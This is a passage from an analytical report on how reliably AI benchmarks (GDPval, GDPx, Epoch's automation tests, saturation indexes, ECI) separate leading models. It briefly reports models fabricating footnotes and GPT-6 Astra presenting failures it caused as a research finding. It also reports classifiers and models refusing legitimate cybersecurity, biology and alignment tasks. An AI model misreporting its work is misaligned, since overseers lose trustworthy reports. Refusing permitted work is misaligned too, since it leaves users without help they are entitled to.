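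Whether GDPval separated those two models depends on how one counts ties. If wins and ties both count, the gap is 3 points, which wouldn't be reliable even on all 1,320 tasks. If only wins count, GPT-5.2 Pro leads by 60% to 50%, which is 2.1 standard errors even if OpenAI used only the 220 public tasks. The weaker model matched or beat the professional nearly as often as the stronger one, but more of its results were ties. However, the highest possible win rate is uncertain, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work.

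GDPval was also an attempt to predict when AI would take over jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that models matched the experts soon after the benchmark's release, while the effect on the economy remained small. One reason is that every task comes with a clear brief and the files it needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is and where the relevant files are. Artificial Analysis has its own version, GDPval-AA, in which a language model judges two models' work side by side, with no human work in the comparison. The company's main index doesn't include GDPval-AA.

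Artificial Analysis gives more weight to AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index. Its 91 private tasks, drawn from four scenarios, require agents to produce finished files. The Elo rating combines success on a rubric with the quality of the analysis and presentation, so better presentation can make up for somewhat weaker analysis. Based on head-to-head comparisons on 91 tasks, a lead has to be about 70 Elo points, or a 60% win rate, to be reliable. Comparisons with other models make the estimated lead somewhat more precise, but tasks from the same scenario probably resemble each other, which makes it less precise.

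GDP.pdf tests whether a model can answer questions about a long document without tools. It has 100 public tasks in ten fields, and a language model grades each answer all-or-nothing against a rubric. For two models near the middle of the scale, a lead must be about 14 points to be reliable if their scores are treated as independent. Pairing the scores by task and accounting for the five attempts per task would lower that threshold. GDP.pdf counts for 5% of the index, so a 14-point lead moves the total by only 0.7 points.

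### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's tasks have no public brief that a developer could train for, and the graders are people who would otherwise use the results. The project began in February 2026, when Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of an economic model, but many of the new version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article and revised it after about forty comments, but Ho still thought it would be easier to start again. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied a post to a publishing site and made up the footnotes. Epoch AI published Ho's estimate that AI had a 5 to 10% chance of managing each task by the end of the year.

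The larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports, had 11 tasks in October. Epoch AI lists five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of the six models got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each had one attempt per task, with no help.

Graders then checked the work by hand against a rubric of the requirements Epoch AI has for its own employees. A score of 100% would mean that the organisation could leave the task to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each.

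A model can score 65% without doing 65% of the work, because the requirements it met may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it.

In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra mistakenly set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic and given many examples of the house style, put so much information into one chart that the message was hard to find. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple, readable chart. The models did better on coding and data analysis, where the goal was clear.

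Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, from these results because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this task in its daily work. If it had stayed as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had got full marks on it, the model's average would have been about 68%. As with CritPt, removing tasks that models can already do makes progress look slower than it is.

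### The 17-point gap

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, so the test separates them only because it gives partial credit; all-or-nothing grading would have given all six zero.

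Fable 5.2 left 18% of the requirements unmet and Astra left 35%, so a person finishing the work would have about twice as many requirements left to meet with Astra. The difference doesn't yet matter to an employer who wants to hand over a whole task, because neither model is good enough for that.

The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Results from October hinted at the same pattern. Fable 5.1 trailed GPT-6 Astra by 3 points on the index but matched it on Epoch AI's work. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over older models rather than to compare models with people, and often include only tasks that are easy to mark. Developers also sometimes train their models for the benchmark. Such training could raise one developer's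 scores more than another's, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

In the research tasks, Hong describes models reusing existing ideas, relying on their first attempts and having trouble picking out the main findings. These failures explain the gap between models less well than they explain why no model reached 100%. Like stopping too early on OSWorld 2.0, they separate models only if some models fail this way more often than others.

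Astra probably scored lower than Fable 5.2 on data centre analysis, where two Claude models worked at the level of a paid contractor. If the five areas count equally, a single area could produce the 17-point gap only if the two models were 85 points apart in it, so Astra must have missed requirements that Fable 5.2 met in several areas.

This could happen if Astra is more likely to stop at its first attempt. In October's pilot experiment, the low limit on text spoiled the set-up, then the data, and then the conclusion. A model that investigated why the answers were empty would have avoided all three problems. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the evidence comes from an earlier model on a single task.

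The small number of tasks is the main reason for caution. Whether 17 points is more than chance depends on how much the difference between the two models varies from task to task. If the November round had 11 tasks, as in October, and the standard deviation of the difference was 20 points, the standard error is 6 points and the gap is 2.8 standard errors. If the standard deviation was 30 points, the gap is only 1.9 standard errors. To be reliable, the gap must exceed about 2.2 standard errors, a stricter threshold than for a larger test, because 11 tasks give a poor estimate of the variation. The gap therefore passes if the standard deviation is below about 25 points, which is likely but not certain. By the same reasoning, the models that tied in October could truly differ by ten points or more.

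All the tasks also come from one employer, Epoch AI, which does research and publishes charts. A law firm or a hospital might find a different gap, or the opposite one. Some requirements, such as the style of a graphic, partly reflect Epoch's own taste. The benefit of using one employer's tasks is that the graders know exactly what they would accept.

When people grade by hand, two graders may disagree, and one who recognises a model's style may be kinder or harsher to it. If the same person grades every model on a task, that person's general strictness mostly cancels out when the models are compared with each other, but not when October's scores are compared with November's. Fable's rise from 65% to 82% is therefore harder to interpret than its lead over Astra. Replacing people with language models might not help, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human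 work. That is also a concern for every test in which a language model picks the winner.

### GDPx

A test with more tasks and more fields would answer some of these objections. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced one, *GDPx*, for SemiAnalysis, a firm that publishes research on chips and AI. They think GDPval is wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy, since companies will pay for the best models in only some fields. GDPx covers 11 of these fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, biology, law and AI research. Fourteen specialised companies helped make its 206 tasks.

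SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* had ample headroom at launch, when the best model scored 12.0%, but the leaders were hard to tell apart. In a comparison of 13 models, Claude Opus 5.5 came first. GPT-6 Astra, in third place with 9.6%, was 0.8 standard errors behind it, and Muse Wonder, in ninth with 6.8%, was 1.8 standard errors behind. The highest-ranked model that Opus 5.5 reliably beat was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in tenth with 5.4%.

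New models soon raised the scores. Kan and colleagues published these on 26 November. The errors treat each task as pass or fail.

| Model | Rank | Score | Gap to GPT-6.2 Astra in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 | 19.3% | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2 | 16.4% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 10.9% | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
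| Gemini 4 Neon | 6 | 10.1% | 9.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is reliably ahead of both Gemini models, but not of Fable 5.2. Scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every score is either 0 or 1, so the partial credit on some GDPx tasks makes the true errors smaller, if anything. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the errors further.

Kan and colleagues describe Astra and Fable as decisively above all other models. The total scores don't show a decisive lead for Fable 5.2, which is 5.5 points, or 1.6 standard errors, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon.

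GDPx has enough headroom to stay useful for a long time, but confirming a 2.9-point lead at this score level would take about 1,300 tasks. Confirming the same difference in ability would take about 800 tasks of ideal difficulty, where scores are near 50%. At launch, nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law, so if the 11 fields are equally large, about 37 of the 206 tasks contributed nothing to the ranking. Those tasks may separate models later, once some models can do them.

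Results for single fields are even less certain. Each field has about 19 tasks and scores are near 20%, so two models have to be roughly 25 points apart for the difference to be reliable. At launch, Opus 5.5 came first in three fields and GPT-6 Astra in two, but a first place in one field can easily be luck.

### Refusals and partial credit

Some of the gaps on GDPx come from safety classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests or answers and block them. They sometimes stop a model from working on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Kan and colleagues found that this lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They consider Meta's Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity by a meaningful margin, and they think Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology because its classifiers were weaker.

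Refusals can reverse a ranking. Suppose the 11 fields have equal numbers of tasks. Model A could solve 20% of the tasks in every field but refuses all of them in three fields, while model B refuses none and solves 15% in every field. A then scores 14.5% and B scores 15%, although A does better in all eight fields it answers. Refusing also limits A's maximum score to 73% without affecting B's, whereas errors in the answer key lower the maximum for every model.

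The launch ranking also changed when Kan and colleagues left out the three affected fields. On the full test, Muse Wonder Full was fourth with 9.0%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 8.5%. Without those fields, models from Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the top, Gemini 4 Carbon was the only other model near them, and Meta's models were well behind.

The full ranking suits someone choosing a product, because a biologist whose request the classifier blocks gets no benefit from the model's knowledge. The reduced ranking comes closer to comparing ability, but it has fewer tasks, about 150 if the fields are equally large, which makes the standard errors about 17% larger.

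Changes in refusals can also look like changes in ability over time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9.7 points more than GPT-6 Astra, a gap of 2.8 standard errors. The newer model's classifiers are weaker, so it may have been able to attempt more tasks. But Kan and colleagues found that the model itself refuses some tasks that the old classifiers blocked, so the net effect is unclear.

The second November ranking again leaves out the three fields, and it also switches finance and law from pass-or-fail grading to partial credit, so tasks that no model completes still provide some information. OpenAI's models lead both rankings. Because the second ranking changes both the fields and the grading, any other movement between the two could come from either change.

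## What predicts saturation across sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks to find out why some stop separating the leading models. Age and a small number of items were the most consistent predictors of a tie at the top. The study also tested the common explanations that public questions leak into training data, that answer formats make guessing easy, and that developers train for popular tests. Private test sets had no reliable effect, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The study's measure of saturation can also give a high value to a benchmark whose top models clearly differ.

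### How the study chose its benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues started with 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports used 190 benchmarks. To stay in the study, a benchmark had to appear in at least five reports, use only text, and have public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and fairly recent results. The researchers found two more candidates by searching highly cited papers, then added some benchmarks of underrepresented kinds, such as multilingual ones.

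The final set runs from reading tests of the 2010s, such as SQuAD and GLUE, to Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmarks ranged in age from one month to more than nine years. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties for the benchmarks, including the release date, number of items, languages, answer format, known errors, how the creators produced the items, and whether the answers are public.

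### The saturation index

The study measures saturation from the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, the fifth-best score, $s_5$, and the number of items, $n$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}} \qquad\qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index $S$ is 1 when the top five models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the error in that gap. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

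$R$ is calculated like the gap measured in standard errors, using the formula for independent scores, but with $\sqrt{n}$ in place of $n$. Akhtar and colleagues made this change because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items. With the full count, those benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever look saturated.

SWE-bench Verified shows the effect. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a spread of 1.3 points among its top five models in data up to March 2026. If the best score was 80.9% and the fifth 79.6%, the calculation is:

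| | With $\sqrt{n}$ | With $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items in the formula | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 11.9 points | 2.5 points |
| $R$ | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Index $S$ | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Both versions place SWE-bench Verified at high saturation or above, which is reasonable given such a small gap. Their results differ much more on other benchmarks. The table below shows the five cases Akhtar and colleagues work through and adds the results with the full item count.

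| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index with $\sqrt{n}$ | Gap in standard errors, with $n$ | Index with $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 | under 0.001 |

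LiveCodeBench, a programming test, counts as highly saturated even though its best model leads the fifth by 2.9 standard errors. Comparing the best of five models with the worst exaggerates the difference somewhat, because even five equally good models with independent errors would typically be spread over about 1.6 standard errors. The spread therefore has to reach about 2.7 standard errors to be reliable evidence that the models differ. LiveCodeBench's spread is just above that threshold, and the spread on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is well above it.

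If the index used the full item count with the same cut-offs, five equally good models with a typical spread of 1.6 standard errors would get about 0.07, which the study classes as low saturation. Using the square root of the count avoids this, but it also labels many benchmarks as saturated when their top models do differ. For a test of 500 items with scores near 80%, any spread under about 7 points counts as high saturation. I think the spread in standard errors, judged against 2.7, would be a better measure than either.

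### What the study found

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. Akhtar and colleagues had six hypotheses about which benchmarks saturate faster:

| Expected to saturate faster | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests (56, against 4 private) | Models may have memorised the answers | No reliable difference |
| English-only tests (44, against 16 multilingual) | Training data is mostly English | Difference mostly explained by age |
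| Tests with model-generated items | Such items tend to have patterns that models can exploit | Expert-written tests held up better than crowdsourced ones, but age is a confounder |
| Closed-ended tests (28, against 31 open-ended) | Models can guess or eliminate options | No reliable difference |
| Older and more popular tests | Developers have had longer to optimise for them | Age mattered; citations did not once age was included |
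| Tests built from templates (14, against 46 without) | Items resemble each other | No reliable difference |

The evidence on age is mixed. The average index rose from 0.51 in the youngest of three age groups to 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest, but this trend could be due to chance. Age became a consistent predictor only in a regression that also included the number of items and other properties. This could happen if older benchmarks tend to be larger, since their size would partly hide the effect of age.

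The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but this figure measures its fit to the same 60 benchmarks used to estimate it, and it has at least nine predictors. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the regression could predict how long a new benchmark will last.

The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If the top five models are spread over 5 points near 80%, the index is 0.92 for a test with 100 items and 0.46 for one with 10,000. The advice to make tests larger is sound, but it follows from the formula for the standard error, and the 60 benchmarks add little evidence for it.

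### Two explanations for the effect of age

Akhtar and colleagues favour exposure as the explanation for why older benchmarks are more saturated. Developers repeatedly tune their models against the same test, and some of its items end up in training data, so scores bunch together. A simpler explanation is that models have improved. A test from 2019 was written for much weaker models, and today's best models would score near its maximum even if they had never seen it.

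The study can't distinguish between these because its listed predictors include no measure of difficulty, which the response curve suggests is the most important predictor to include. Difficulty might also explain why expert-written tests resisted saturation better. Experts wrote many of the recent, difficult tests, such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, whereas many older reading tests relied on crowdworkers.

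New items of the same kind and difficulty would show which explanation is right for a given test. Models that have improved should do as well on the new items as on the old ones, but they will do much worse if exposure inflated the old scores. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces and 0 out of 10 recent ones. That difference is too large to be luck, so unless the recent problems were much harder, GPT-4 had memorised the older ones.

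Model improvement seems to be the main reason for saturation on FrontierMath, since the best model nearly solved Tier 4 even though almost all of the problems are private.

### Limits of the study

The count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the settings. When Akhtar and colleagues used the top three models instead of the top five, only 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category. With the full item count, only 18% did. The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated was much more stable, with correlations of about 0.9. We can therefore be fairly confident that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but not that "nearly half" are saturated.

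The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the highest reachable score, which puts the top model at the maximum by definition. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though its best score is only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues recognise that this looks like stagnation, but they still count LiveBench among the 29.

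In slides on the study, Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation can go out of date faster than regulators can change them. The worst case for regulators is when models tie on a faulty test, because the tie can make an open question about what the models can do look settled.

The data contain at least one error. The study lists GPQA Diamond with 564 questions, but it has 198. Correcting this raises its index from 0.80 to 0.88, which is still in the high category.

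The more serious limit is the choice of benchmarks. Only about four of the 60 are agentic: SWE-bench, τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. The study includes only text benchmarks, which rules out computer-use tests such as OSWorld. It therefore mostly covers exams and other short tasks, and is weak evidence about how quickly agentic tests saturate.

### Why testers moved to private tests

Four private benchmarks are too few to support the claim, in an earlier abstract by Akhtar and colleagues, that hiding test data "shows no protective effect". If the index has a standard deviation of 0.3 across benchmarks, which is plausible for values between 0 and 1, the private ones would have to average about 0.3 lower than the public ones for the difference to be reliable. With 30 benchmarks of each kind, a difference of 0.15 would be enough.

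The study probably has so few private benchmarks because of how it chose them. A developer can't easily run a test whose items someone else keeps secret, so such tests rarely appear in five developer reports.

Several testers nevertheless chose private tests in 2026. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February, it recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro as a stopgap. It had found some contamination there, but less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It also promised to invest in privately written benchmarks, arguing that they cost more but are increasingly necessary. In October, Artificial Analysis reported that tests with private items or answers now made up 60% of its main index, the first time they had been the majority.

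These decisions are compatible with the study's result, because a private test can be worthwhile even if it saturates as fast as a public one. Suppose model A can solve 70% of a test's items and model B 60%. If both have also memorised the same random 40% of the answers, they score 82% and 76%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If only B has memorised them, B wins by 76% to 70%. Contamination can therefore narrow, widen or reverse a gap. Keeping the items private makes any gap more likely to reflect ability, but the models may still score the same.

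The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old Artificial Analysis index and 12 points behind on the new one. The secrecy of the new index's private tests can't be the main reason for the 12-point gap, because two public benchmarks, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, account for about 7 of those points while making up only a quarter of the index. The difficulty, subject and newness of the tasks are more likely reasons.

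One drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check the items, whereas OpenAI was able to audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. Truong and colleagues add that a company may have a conflict of interest if it writes a private test and also sells services to the developers it ranks. They propose keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The publisher of the SAT, an American college admissions test, similarly keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

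Even a private test isn't fully secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could store it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. If such an environment can hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester, it would keep the test secret without requiring either to trust the other.

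### The selection effect

Comparing types of benchmark is also difficult because testers build and keep the benchmarks on which current models differ. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* describes how testers often replace a benchmark with a harder version once it no longer separates the leading models. Most benchmarks in use at any time therefore still separate those models, and many are new.

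This can make a type of test look better than it is. Suppose every benchmark separates the leading models for exactly two years and then stops, whatever its type. Most exams are old and most agentic tests are new:

| | Exams | Agentic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Under two years old (all separate the leaders) | 10 | 16 |
| Over two years old (none separate the leaders) | 30 | 4 |
| Share that separate the leaders | 25% | 80% |

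In this example, agentic tests look more than three times as good as exams, even though the type of test makes no difference. The difference between actual exams and agentic tests may also be partly due to something other than the type of test.

How models are selected can also affect a comparison of two benchmarks. Amin found that the five best models on SWE-bench Verified were nearly tied there but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. This comparison probably overstates how much better GPQA Diamond separates the leaders, because choosing models for their high coding scores forces those scores close together, while nothing similar limits their GPQA scores. Choosing the five best models on GPQA Diamond would probably have narrowed the spread there and widened it on SWE-bench Verified.

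Age doesn't fully explain saturation. The two halves of HLE-Diamond are the same age and size, but only the knowledge half separated the top two models. The top two were also less than one standard error apart on GDPx and Terminal-Bench-Science, even though both tests date from the second half of 2026.

To separate the effect of type from that of age, designers would have to write exams, agentic tests and other types at the same time, with equal numbers of items and similar starting difficulty. They would choose the items without seeing results from the models under comparison, and keep every test running even if it never separated the models. Testers would then run each new leading model on all the tests for about two years and compare the gaps between models in logits. If agentic tests still showed larger gaps than exams, task type would be a cause of the difference.

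An easier option is to compare how well every benchmark, including retired ones, separated the leading models at the same age, for example one year after release. EvalEval's *Benchmark Saturation*, the code that accompanies the study, already has tools for tracking scores over time on two public leaderboards. But the 14 benchmarks it lists for those leaderboards are all exams or other short tasks, so someone would have to collect the same data for agentic tests.

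The effect of secrecy is easier to isolate. The designers of a new test could split its items at random, publish one half and keep the other private. The halves would have the same age, format and difficulty, apart from chance, so a growing gap between scores on them would have to come from publication. With 500 items in each half, a model scoring near 60% would need to do about 6 points better on the public half for the difference to be reliable. Artificial Analysis has done something similar with AA-Omniscience, publishing a subset of questions calibrated to give the same results as the private ones. A later model that does clearly better on the public questions has probably seen them in training.

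## Whether the gaps show one ability or several

If every benchmark measured the same general ability, they would all rank models in the same order, apart from chance differences. Their rankings nearly agree when the models span several years. Models from the same year have more distinct strengths, and even the size of the leading model's advantage over open-weight models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the October 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader, up from 3 points on the previous version.

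### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI calculates it from scores on 41 benchmarks, using the logistic response curve from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI fits the curve to the scores alone, without data on release dates or computation, to estimate each model's ability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another, so any four or more suitable scores are enough to place a model on the scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

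The slope determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult. The last two rows below add what the slopes imply, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024 and the formula for independent scores near 50%.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
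| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points to go from 20% to 80% | 35 | 13 |
| Time for the best models to gain that much | 2.5 years | 11 months |
| Items needed to separate models 2 ECI points apart | about 1,250 | about 180 |

The steeper benchmark lasts less than half as long but needs only about a seventh as many items to detect the same difference. Both lifetimes roughly match Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

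The index itself can't rank the leaders reliably. In Epoch AI's data from summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, and each estimate had a 90% interval about 6 points wide. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had 157.3, about 2.1 standard errors behind Fable 5 if the errors are independent. At 14 points a year, that gap is between four and five months of progress. GPT-4, from March 2023, was 36 points behind Fable 5.

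The procedure gives every model a single number whether or not there is a single ability, so the index's existence does not show that there is one. A better test is how well the number predicts scores. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. That is a good fit, but it is easier to get when models span several years, as theirs did.

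### What the correlations measure

A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI reports a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, although its description of the method mentions only 15. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. If mathematics and coding were unrelated abilities, one would expect a much larger drop.

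But correlations this high can arise even when two tests rank models of the same age in unrelated orders. Suppose ten old models and ten new ones take two tests. Every new model beats every old one on both tests, but within each group, a model's rank on one test is unrelated to its rank on the other. The expected rank correlation is still 0.75. With four generations of five models each, it would be 0.94.

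Epoch AI makes the same point about its own data. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank similarly on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models from December 2024 onwards, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other benchmarks. In its newsletter, Epoch AI adds that the wide range of dates helps explain why correlations are high even on benchmarks where current models differ.

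Comparing only models of the same age causes the opposite problem, because noise hides real agreement. Suppose each of five leading models has the same true score on two 200-item tests, and these true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across the models. Each observed score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the expected correlation between the two tests' results is only 0.24, even though one ability explains all the real differences. A low correlation among leading models is therefore weak evidence of separate abilities, unless the tests are large.

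Amin's data fall between these extremes. Across 34 models from June 2024 to March 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond have a correlation of 0.72, so either score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Part of this correlation still arises because newer models tend to score higher on both.

Benchmarks can also correlate because they test overlapping skills. Ihle and Bynke note that performance on SWE-Bench Pro depends mainly on agentic coding skill and somewhat on mathematical skill. Its scores would therefore correlate to some extent with those of a math benchmark even if the two skills were unrelated.

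### How many dimensions the scores have

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Each sum is called a component. If one ability explained all the differences between models, only the first component would account for more variation than the components found in random data.

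Studies of general benchmarks agree that the first dimension is by far the largest, but disagree on whether there are others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and no second factor accounted for more than would be expected by chance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the first factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation in another dataset, and that up to three factors exceeded chance. On tests of human intelligence, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60%.

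Larger models, like newer ones, do better at nearly everything, so a large first factor may reflect size or release date rather than an ability. Kearns analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and found that the dominant factor mostly reflected model size. When he explicitly included size in the statistical model, this factor disappeared and more specific abilities became visible.

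The method doesn't always find one dominant factor, as safety benchmarks show. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation, and three factors described the results best. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless ones. Making a model stricter raises its scores on the first two tests but lowers its score on the third. Mathematics and coding have no such obvious conflict, so a developer can raise both scores.

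### The component named after Claude

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the ECI, limited to benchmarks from 2023 or later. The first component accounts for about half of the variation and has positive weights on all the benchmarks that matter most to it. These are the largest weights in the second:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
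| The Agent Company | Office tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model with a high value on this component is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would predict. Claude models had the five highest values and OpenAI models had the five lowest, so a colleague of the article's author recognised the pattern as "Claude".

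This component is only borderline distinguishable from random data. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which could strengthen or weaken such patterns. Ho and colleagues found something similar with a different method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its general ability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. But both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of scores, so the second is not independent confirmation.

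To see whether models have become more specialised, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated the first component of the same four benchmarks for successive generations of models. It accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. But with only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component of about 60%, so the later figure is no evidence of specialisation. Krakauer partly acknowledges this by calling the results provisional.

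### Subject scales

Epoch AI also calculates an ECI for individual subjects. For a mathematics ECI, for example, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's ability from the mathematics benchmarks alone (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

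| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra leads by 2 points overall but trails by 3 in software engineering. If the subject scores are about as precise as the general scores from the summer, a 3-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors. The subject scores are probably less precise, since they use fewer benchmarks.

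A pattern that repeats across models is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general ECI predicted and worse in mathematics, though Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had narrowed the mathematics gap to less than 1 point.

The weakness in mathematics did not last. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, while Fable 5 reached 88% in June. Epoch AI had corrected the answer key by then, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

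OpenAI's November models show that progress can be uneven within a single series too. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra on the main index but nothing on a separate index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the main index and lost 3 on the coding index, mostly because it left out key facts when answering questions about code. Kan and colleagues, using different tasks, also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, even though it came first on GDPx overall.

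The subject scales can't show which subject is improving faster, because Epoch AI adjusts each one so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. If models had improved twice as much in mathematics as in coding between those two releases, both scales would still show a rise of 20 points. The scales can show only whether a particular model is ahead of or behind the usual pattern.

### Six leaders on nine tests

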